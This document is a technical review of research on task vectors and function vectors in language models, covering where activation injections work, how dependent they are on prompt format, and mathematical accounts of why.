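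Vectors for later subtasks appeared at the commas between outputs. When the researchers copied the activation at a comma in an eight-example prompt and inserted it at the matching comma of a zero-shot answer, the next output was correct in 20% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. With the activation from the colon instead, accuracy was below 1%. The comma vector worked for only the next output, and accuracy on later outputs was below 2%.

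On some long-answer tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a whole list, a single injection at the colon was enough to produce the complete answer. The effect faded most clearly when the parts of the answer were separate tasks.

This matters for target formats in which the answer doesn't come first. In their prose experiments, Todd and colleagues added the vector again at every generated token, so the results don't show whether a single injection would have lasted until the antonym. In a chat reply with a few introductory words, the effect of a single injection could weaken before the answer. The DeepMind experiments don't test this directly, because introductory words are not a separate task.

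### Replacing one token or many

Cheng and Zhang (2026) report in *Single-Position Intervention Fails* that replacing the activation at a single token never transfers a task, and that transferring one requires replacing the activations at many tokens at once. This seems to contradict most of the work on task vectors.

The eight tasks are writing a word in upper case, giving its first letter, repeating it, counting its letters, doubling a number, classifying a word's sentiment, giving an antonym and continuing a pattern of letters. The main model is the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. The source and target prompts each contain five examples in the form `Input: cat Output: CAT`, but for different tasks. If the source task is upper case and the target task is repeating a word, an injection succeeds when the model answers the target prompt's query with "CAT" instead of "cat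 cat".

Cheng and Zhang first trained probes, classifiers that assign an activation to the task whose average activation is nearest. From layer 4 on, the probes identified the task with 100% accuracy at the last token of the examples and at the separator after them. At the first token of the query, accuracy peaked at 83% in layer 12, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

They then averaged the activations from ten source prompts and replaced one token's activation in the target prompt with that average. Transfer was 0% at every layer for both the last token of the examples and the first token of the query. Replacing the separator's activation at layer 14 also gave 0% transfer. In the layer-14 tests, the model still performed the target task with 93% to 97% accuracy.

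Replacing many tokens at layer 8 gave very different results. The figures below come from 50 test prompts for the pair from upper case to repeating a word.

| Tokens replaced in the target prompt | Transfer |
|---|---|
| All tokens of the five examples | 96% |
| Only the output parts | 94% |
| Only the input parts | 0% |

Transfer required replacing nearly all the output tokens. Replacing a random ten of the about 19 output tokens gave 10% transfer on average over three task pairs, compared with 90% when all 19 or so were replaced. Replacing only the last example had no effect.

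Cheng and Zhang conclude that the answers in the examples carry the task, but their data don't quite isolate the answers. They describe the output part as everything in "Output: Y", which includes the label and its colon. The token count fits this description, since two tokens for "Output:" and about 1.8 for an upper-case word make 19 over five examples. The colons may also contribute, because the DeepMind researchers found usable vectors there.

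The 96% is also far from typical. Only seven of the 56 ordered pairs of tasks reached 50%, all of them involving upper case, repetition, word length or doubling. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7% over all pairs, but the values in their full matrix average 12.3%. Their summary of that matrix also adds up to 57 pairs instead of 56.

Some transfers may have failed because the queries come from the target task, and the source task may have no sensible answer for them. Doubling is undefined for a word like "cat", so it is unsurprising that doubling never transferred to any other task. Upper case transferred to doubling 100% of the time, but the number 5 is unchanged in upper case, so the model could succeed by repeating its input. Cheng and Zhang suggest that the difference arises because upper case has a more general output template, but the undefined answers are a simpler explanation.

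Cheng and Zhang also tested whether transfer depends on the output format. Transfer was 0% from upper case to upper case with a full stop, and from word length in digits to word length in words. It was 90% between "cat cat" and "cat, cat", and 95% to 100% between the sentiment labels "positive/negative" and "good/bad". They infer that the examples' activations encode a template for the output instead of an abstract task. The evidence is mixed, because some small format changes block transfer completely and others hardly affect it. Most of these tests used only 10 or 20 prompts.

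### Whether the failure conflicts with zero-shot injection

A single injection at the last token raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, so the 0% reported by Cheng and Zhang can't hold for all single-token injections. Their result could differ because their target prompt contains examples of a competing task or because they replaced other tokens.

The competing examples clearly matter for some of the positions. When Cheng and Zhang set the activation at the last token of the examples to zero, or to random values, the model still performed its task perfectly. That token isn't necessary, because the model can still use the other examples. Putting a different task there is therefore unlikely to change the answer. The results of gradually replacing output tokens also fit this explanation, since transfer stays low as long as a substantial part of the original examples remains.

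But examples in the target prompt don't block an injection at the last token. Function vectors worked better on shuffled-label prompts, which contain ten misleading examples, than on zero-shot queries. Shuffled labels don't show a consistent rival task, so they compete less with the injected vector than Cheng and Zhang's prompts do. An English antonym vector did overcome a consistent rival task in the mixed prompts of Opiełka and colleagues, but those prompts also contained antonym examples and the injection was strong.

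Position is probably the more important difference. The three tokens that Cheng and Zhang replaced all come before the colon that precedes the model's answer, and they don't report testing that colon. In the DeepMind results, activations from most earlier tokens fail even on zero-shot queries, where nothing competes with them. A result of 0% at these positions is therefore expected, and it doesn't show that a single token can never be enough.

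Function vectors may succeed because attention heads gather task information from across the examples at the last token. Todd and colleagues found that the heads in their function vectors attend mainly to the example outputs, the same part of the prompt that Cheng and Zhang had to replace. This explanation is more likely than Cheng and Zhang's, which is that averaging over many prompts captures information spread over many tokens. Cheng and Zhang also averaged over ten prompts in their own experiment and still got 0%, and Hendel's vector can come from a single prompt.

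This account also explains why replacing the examples works only in a narrow range of layers. Transfer for the upper-case pair was 15% at layer 4, 96% at layer 8, 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. By layer 16, the task information from the examples has presumably already reached the last token, so replacing them has little effect. The best layer was at about 30% of the depth in all four models that Cheng and Zhang tested, with transfer between 40% and 90%. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because Cheng and Zhang report using ten prompts for every layer except layer 8, and ten prompts can't produce figures such as 15% or 18%.

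This 30% may match the one-third convention only by coincidence. Replaced examples have to be in place before the attention heads read them, but an injection at the last token can come after that, as long as enough layers remain to act on the vector. If the target prompt contains competing examples, an early injection at the last token might do worse than a later one, because the heads could still add information about the competing task afterwards.

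### Changing the template

The best layer could shift with the template for the same reason. After the injection, the attention heads have no examples to read in a zero-shot query, but they do in a prompt with examples. A long question may also take more layers to process than `big →`. A shift would especially affect Hendel's replacement method, because it uses the same layer in both prompts. If one template yields its best vectors at layer 12 and injection into another works best at layer 16, a sweep over a single shared layer will never try that combination. Testing it requires choosing the extraction and injection layers separately.

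Two studies examined how the best layer varies, but neither compared templates. Da Silva and colleagues found that it varies between models and tasks. The DeepMind researchers also found some variation between tasks, but mostly within the middle layers. For a subset of tasks, they got very similar results whether or not they chose a new layer for each number of examples.

Todd and colleagues compared templates only at layer 9 of GPT-J, and they used the same layer for prose. Their drop from 57.5% to 40.0% in new templates may therefore be partly a real loss and partly the result of using a layer that suits the original template better. Davidson and colleagues used only one template and cited these results as a reason not to test more, so that decision relies on tests at a single layer. Nadaf's search covered eight templates per task, but a best score for each doesn't show whether the same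 layer works well for all of them.

There is even less evidence on which token position works best. All but two of the 20 new templates end in a colon, and the DeepMind experiments compare tokens within one question-and-answer format. The last token before the answer seems the natural choice in any template, because the model predicts the answer from there. In a chat prompt or a prose sentence, though, the answer may come several tokens after the prompt ends, and nobody can know in advance which token will precede it.

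Measuring the shift in layers would take little compute. A sweep of all 28 GPT-J layers over the 20 templates and six main tasks needs 3,360 combinations, while the search by Da Silva and colleagues nominally needs about 22,500 for a single model with 32 layers. The experimenter could choose the layer once on the original template, then again for each new template using separate queries. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the 17.5-point drop comes from the choice of layer.

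## Mathematical accounts of format dependence and vectors designed to reduce it

A layer sweep can find where a vector works in a new template, but it doesn't explain why the vector works there and fails at other layers. Several explanations in effect treat a task vector as the sum of a task part and a format part. The geometry of such sums also shows why the similarity of two vectors is poor evidence of whether they transfer between formats.

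### Task parts and format parts

Here is an invented illustration. Every vector has a task part $t$ of length 1 and a format part $f$ of length 3, and any two parts are perpendicular unless they are the same. The squared length of each vector is 1 + 9 = 10, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{t_1\cdot t_2 + f_1\cdot f_2}{10}$$

| Pair of vectors | Task parts | Format parts | Cosine similarity |
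|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms from open questions, antonyms from multiple choice | Same | Perpendicular | (1 + 0) / 10 = 0.1 |
| Antonyms from multiple choice, plurals from multiple choice | Perpendicular | Same | (0 + 9) / 10 = 0.9 |

The first two vectors look almost unrelated, although both carry the antonym task. The other two look nearly identical, although they carry different tasks.

Cosine similarity gives most weight to the longest part of each vector, while the effect of an injection depends on which parts affect the later layers. If only the task part affects them, the vectors in the first pair are interchangeable despite their similarity of 0.1, and swapping those in the second pair produces plurals instead of antonyms. If the format part also makes an opening bracket more likely, the first pair may no longer be interchangeable. Vectors can therefore transfer despite low similarity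 or fail to transfer despite high similarity, which fits Nadaf's finding that similarity hardly helps to predict transfer accuracy.

Both numbers in the table come from the same lengths, and they resemble the pattern that Opiełka and colleagues measured in function vectors. This doesn't prove that real vectors are sums of this kind, but one could test the idea by subtracting the plural vector from the antonym vector within each format. In the illustration, the format parts cancel, so both differences equal the antonym part minus the plural part and their cosine similarity is 1. If the differences between real vectors were still nearly perpendicular across formats, the format would have to change the task part itself.

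Averaging over formats removes the format part more slowly. The average of $n$ antonym vectors, each from a different format, keeps the whole task part, while its format part has length $3/\sqrt{n}$. Shrinking the format part to the length of the task part would take nine formats.

### One vector per task, or one per task and format

The simplest theory has no format part at all. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, give each task $k$ a single direction $a_k$, and a second direction $b_k$ for what distinguishes the words within the task. An input word and its answer are

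$$x = 0.1\,a_k \pm b_k \qquad\qquad y = a_k \pm b_k$$

plus noise, with the same sign in both. Adding $a_k$ to the input gives $1.1\,a_k \pm b_k$, which is close to the answer. If task $k$ is naming capitals, the vector $a_k$ takes "Japan" to "Tokyo" and "Poland" to "Warsaw".

Template words are extra tokens with their own directions, perpendicular to every $a_k$ and $b_k$. In the phrase "the capital of Japan", "the" and "of" would be template words, while "capital" would supply $a_k$ directly. Bu and colleagues study a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent and prove that the result depends on its training data.

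If the model is trained on single question-and-answer sentences, its attention layer learns to produce a vector that lines up with the correct $a_k$ and has almost no component along other tasks, individual words or template tokens. This holds whether the test prompt contains bare word pairs or full question-and-answer examples, and the error can be made as small as desired in both cases, so a vector from one format would also work in the other. If the model is trained on prompts that contain several examples, the vector mixes $a_k$ with $b_k$, and the error doesn't go away. In a simulation with word pairs, it stayed at about 20%.

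Much of this format independence comes from the theory's assumptions. It assumes that every template word is perpendicular to every task from the start, and that the right answer is the same in both formats. The second assumption excludes multiple choice, where the answer becomes a letter. The theory also can't cover antonyms, because a fixed offset can't produce them in both directions. Bu and colleagues restrict their claims to factual recall with one-token answers. Within those limits, their theorem shows that ordinary training can lead a model to ignore template words, but experiments are needed to determine whether large language models do so.

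Opiełka and colleagues argue that task vectors don't still work when the prompt format changes, and that a single vector per function is therefore incomplete. They propose replacing $a^f$, the vector for a function $f$, with $a(f, \varphi)$, which also depends on the format $\varphi$. This is more a description than a theory, because it doesn't specify how function and format combine. The vector could be the sum of a task part and a format part, or there could be an unrelated vector for every combination. If the vectors were sums, a researcher could measure the format part once and subtract it from all of them, but nothing would transfer between unrelated vectors. The subtraction test above would help distinguish these possibilities.

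Opiełka and colleagues also infer that there are several format-specific "basins" instead of a single minimum. If this refers to training, their data don't support it. Bu and colleagues' proof concerns where the weights end up, and a model with one fixed set of weights can still compute different vectors for different prompts.

Function vectors and concept vectors are also perpendicular even when they come from the same format. Opiełka and colleagues take this as a sign that abstract and format-specific task information occupy separate subspaces. This is weak evidence, since unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

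Patching is a more direct way to look for a task subspace. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B on prompts about several factual relations. They ran a correct prompt and a corrupted one, then copied only part of the activation from the first run into the second. Copying the part within a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, under 2% of the model's 4,096, restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost to the corruption. Copying the rest of the activation restored nothing. When the copied part came from a prompt about another relation, the model's predictions shifted towards that relation, while random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

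If the task occupies so few dimensions, most of a vector's format part could lie outside them, and projecting the vector onto the task subspace would remove that part. In the illustration, this would raise the similarity of the two antonym vectors from 0.1 to 1. But the task subspace may also contain format information, because a subspace that separates relations within one template could include directions whose effect depends on that template. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that patching a subspace can steer a model without identifying the directions it normally uses. Their controls reduce this concern, and they don't claim to have recovered the whole mechanism.

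### The vector as one synthetic example

Dong and colleagues instead conjecture that an injected task vector acts like a single worked example made by blending the real ones.

They derive the idea from simplified transformers with linear attention, trained to infer a matrix $W$ from pairs that satisfy $y_i = W x_i$. The prompt presents each pair as input, arrow and output, with the arrow represented by zeros. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain all the inputs and outputs as columns. The first attention layer fills the final arrow with a weighted blend of the examples, up to scaling:

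$$v = \begin{bmatrix} X\beta \\ Y\beta \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $\beta$ contains one weight per example. After injection into a zero-shot prompt, the model treats $X\beta$ as an example's input and $Y\beta$ as its output. Its estimate of the mapping is then

$$W' = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, so every output lies along the single direction $Y\beta$. Such a matrix can't solve most tasks that require turning $x$ into $y$ and also $y$ into $x$. Both outputs would lie along the same direction, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix to $y$ then gives $c^2x$, which must equal $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, and the only solvable cases are copying and negation.

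Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B by mixing a task with its reverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Each cell below gives few-shot accuracy with ten examples, then accuracy with the task vector.

| Task | Forward | Backward | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100%, 91% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 55% |
| English to French | 83%, 84% | 82%, 70% | 54%, 35% |
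| English to Italian | 84%, 78% | 82%, 74% | 70%, 47% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99%, 95% | 100%, 97% | 80%, 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88%, 78% | 94%, 89% | 76%, 51% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100%, 98% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83%, 73% |

The letter-case result is the clearest. With the vector, the model gets the right letter but can't determine which case to use, although it solves the task perfectly with ten real examples. In the language tasks, few-shot accuracy drops too, so the mixed task itself is part of the problem. That doesn't fully explain the vector's lower accuracy, because the vector keeps only about half to two thirds of few-shot accuracy on the mixed tasks, compared with at least 85% in each single direction shown here.

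The two exceptions match the prediction, since copying is the case $y = x$ and antonyms are the case $y = -x$. A simpler explanation is that "give the opposite" is one rule that works in both directions, while changing case requires two rules and a choice between them. The same successes and failures would follow from any account in which a vector encodes one rule, so these results are stronger evidence for a limit on what a single vector can do than for the synthetic example.

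The other results are also mixed. In Llama-13B, a vector from ten examples averaged 72.3% accuracy on zero-shot queries, about the same as two real examples in the prompt (72.9%). On the grammar tasks, the vector reached 85.2%, compared with 56.2% for one real example. If the vector is equivalent to a single example, it is much more effective than an ordinary word pair, which could be because it blends ten examples. Dong and colleagues also inserted a separate vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt, expecting the extra vectors to help with mixed tasks. With four examples in the prompt, accuracy on those tasks was 67.2% without injection, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with several. The additional vectors improved accuracy as predicted, but only slightly.

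All these experiments use arrow prompts, so the account's implications for other templates are inferences. The theory does not model format, since it represents the arrows as zeros. In a real model, however, the activations that make up $X\beta$ and $Y\beta$ would include some information about the template around each example. Injecting a vector from arrow prompts into `Q: big A:` should then have a similar effect to giving the model a prompt with one example in the wrong template, such as "hot → cold" followed by `Q: big A:`.

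It would be easy to compare a real example in the wrong template with a vector from the wrong template. If the real example lowers the model's accuracy as much as the vector does, the synthetic-example account would explain the loss. If the real example works well and the vector doesn't, the cause must be something about the vector or the injection. The account also gives a reason to expect trouble with multiple choice, because an example made from multiple-choice prompts would have a letter as its output.

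### How individual examples add up

The blending itself has better support than the claim that the result acts as one example. To measure what each example contributes, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* blocks attention so that the prompt's last token can read only the query and one example. The function vector from this restricted run, $v_i$, is that example's contribution. The experimenters then fit the function vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

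$$v_{\text{full}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Each position in the prompt has one weight, which stays the same across a batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the fitted vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones. A large part common to all the vectors could produce a high cosine similarity, as in the illustration. This is less of a concern because the fit also passed a comparison with a null model, and injecting the fitted vector into zero-shot queries recovered most of the real vector's accuracy.

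The weights depend on attention, which depends on what the examples show. Normally, later examples receive more attention. The experimenters also built prompts in which two thirds of the examples fit more than one rule. For instance, a capital letter copied unchanged would fit both copying and writing in upper case. In these prompts, the function-vector heads attended more to the examples that showed which rule applied. This effect was stronger when the model could also attend from one example to another, as it can in an ordinary prompt.

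An attention head compares a query vector at the last token with a key vector at each earlier token to determine where to attend, then copies in the value vectors from those tokens. The experimenters recorded these components with and without attention between examples, so they could combine, for example, queries and keys from one run with values from the other. Attention between examples improved function vectors most consistently through the queries and keys, while its effect through the values varied more. So the context mainly helps the heads attend to informative examples, especially when some examples are ambiguous.

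The study uses prompts with a tab between input and output and a line break between examples, so it doesn't test transfer between formats. The sum still has a consequence for format. Suppose each contribution consists of a task part, a format part and something specific to the example, so that $v_i = t + f + e_i$. Then

$$\sum_i w_i v_i = \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)(t + f) + \sum_i w_i e_i$$

The example-specific parts $e_i$ can average out as the number of examples grows, but the ratio of $t$ to $f$ stays the same. If this holds, adding more examples in the same template makes the vector less noisy but no less dependent on that template.

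Attention could limit how much mixing templates within one extraction prompt reduces format dependence. The last token, which supplies the query vector, belongs to one template, so the attention heads might give more weight to examples in that template. Extracting a vector from each template separately and averaging the vectors would weight all templates equally.

### Matching the predictions that real examples produce

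Researchers can also design vectors to meet a stated criterion. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, start from the idea that a good vector should lead to the same predictions as the examples it replaces. For a set of examples $Z$ and a method $f$ of turning them into a vector, they measure the average divergence between the two sets of predictions:

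$$d_{\text{NTP}}(f; Z) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{examples}}(\cdot \mid x, Z)\,\|\,P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x, f(Z))\big)\Big]$$

They calculated this divergence for four existing methods, including those of Hendel and Todd, on four text-classification datasets and two models. Each test used 20 random selections of 30 examples. Lower divergence generally went with higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than −0.6.

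They then designed a vector with this criterion in mind. They record the model's final activation for each of a set of unlabelled queries, once with examples in the prompt ($h_{\text{ex}}$) and once without ($h_0$). Ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients, finds the matrix $W$ that best predicts the difference:

$$h_{\text{ex}} - h_0 \approx W h_0$$

For a new query, the vector is $W h_0$, so it changes with each query, unlike a function vector or a mean-difference vector. Across eight classification datasets and five models, the method raised average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier methods. A vector from a larger model also improved a smaller model's accuracy by 6.4%.

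For transfer between formats, the criterion has one clear advantage over the divergence that Opiełka and colleagues used, which favours weak vectors. It uses the model's behaviour with real examples as the reference, so a vector that has no effect scores badly unless the examples have no effect either.

The weakness of Kwon and colleagues' measure is that it uses only the probabilities of the permitted labels, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that after injection the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6%, "negative" 0.2% and other words the remaining 99.2%. The rescaled probabilities are 75% and 25%, which looks like a confident and perhaps correct answer, although the model would almost certainly write something else. The measure would miss cases where the model writes an opening bracket or the first words of a chat reply instead of a label, which are the failures to expect when the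 format changes.

The main experiments test new datasets, numerical prediction and transfer between model sizes, but not an unseen format. It would be simple to adapt the criterion by taking the reference predictions from real examples in the target format, taking the vector from another format, and computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary.

*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) tests its method in three templates, which use input-and-output labels, question-and-answer labels and arrows. Instead of adding a fixed vector, the method transforms activations at many layers and attention heads, with different transformations for different kinds of token. These operators beat an ordinary task vector in most tests, and were much more stable on tasks where the template strongly affected the baseline. But the experimenters extracted and tested each operator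 in the same template, so the results don't show whether an operator from one template works in another.

### Two learned vectors with different roles

A vector might make the right answer more likely than its competitors without making the model give any of those answers. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) separate these two effects in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*. They train two vectors instead of extracting them, using gradient descent to make the correct answers more likely while keeping the model's weights fixed. They add the vectors to the token embeddings, before the first layer.

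Ding and colleagues use two vectors because two groups of tokens need different changes. They apply the readout vector to the prompt's final token and to the template tokens that introduce the answer. They apply the context vector to most of the other tokens, such as the text of the question and any image. In one image-classification task, the tokens that receive the readout vector accounted for 76% of the training gradient, but a single vector spread over all tokens would have given them less than 2% of the update.

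On the 18 text tasks from Hendel and colleagues, the two vectors reached an average accuracy of 91.5% over five models, compared with 90.8% for fifteen examples in the prompt, 75.8% for Hendel's replacement vectors and 48.2% for function vectors. The comparison favours the learned vectors, which could use up to 256 labelled training queries per task. But training alone doesn't explain their accuracy, because a single learned vector for all tokens scored 27.5 points below the pair where the two groups of tokens needed the most similar changes, and 43.7 points below where they needed the most different ones.

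Ding and colleagues tested each vector's effect by adding it separately to Idefics2, a model that accepts images and text, and asking the model questions about pictures. Without either vector, the first token of the right answer often ranked first among the task's possible answers, but the model almost never produced it. The context vector made the right token rank first more often but rarely changed what the model wrote. The model did answer when given only the readout vector, and the results were best with both vectors.

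So a vector can improve the choice among answers and still score close to zero on accuracy. In tests between formats, a vector that loses only its effect on the form of the output would look as if it had lost the task. Conversely, a vector that does little more than make the model answer could score well, as may have happened with Nadaf's prompts that name the task. Reporting the rank of the right answer alongside accuracy would help with both problems. The separation in Idefics2 may be less clean than it looks, though, because the two vectors were trained together and then tested separately.

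*Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) finds a related division within a single extracted vector. One component identifies the candidate labels, such as "positive" and "negative", another picks between them, and a third contains the remainder. Adjusting the strengths of the first two improved performance across several models and tasks. If a new format mainly disturbed one of these two, a researcher might be able to correct only that one. But gains across models and tasks don't establish transfer to an unseen format.

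Ding and colleagues do directly test one change of format, adding or removing the examples in the prompt. They normally train the vectors on prompts both with and without examples. The table shows accuracy on the text tasks when they train on only one kind.

| Prompts used in training | Tested without examples | Tested with one example |
|---|---|---|
| With and without examples | 92.1% | 92.2% |
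| Only without examples | 91.5% | 88.9% |
| Only with examples | 79.7% | 92.1% |

Vectors trained only on prompts with examples lose 12 points when the examples are removed. Training on both kinds of prompt eliminates this loss without lowering performance in either format. Training on a single format can do more harm in captioning. Two methods that learn adjustments inside every layer, and train only on prompts without examples, scored about 128 and 130 on a standard caption measure with the model LLaVA, but both fell below 5 when the prompt contained even one example.

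This is good evidence that a vector can learn to work in two formats if its training covers both, but not that it would work in a third. The main experiments don't include a template absent from training. The design could be extended to new templates fairly easily, since Ding and colleagues assign the vectors by each token's role in the prompt. In a chat prompt, the header before the reply could take the place of the answer cue. Training on several templates and testing on one left out would show whether the readout vector has learned something general about giving an answer, or only what to do at the delimiters used in training.
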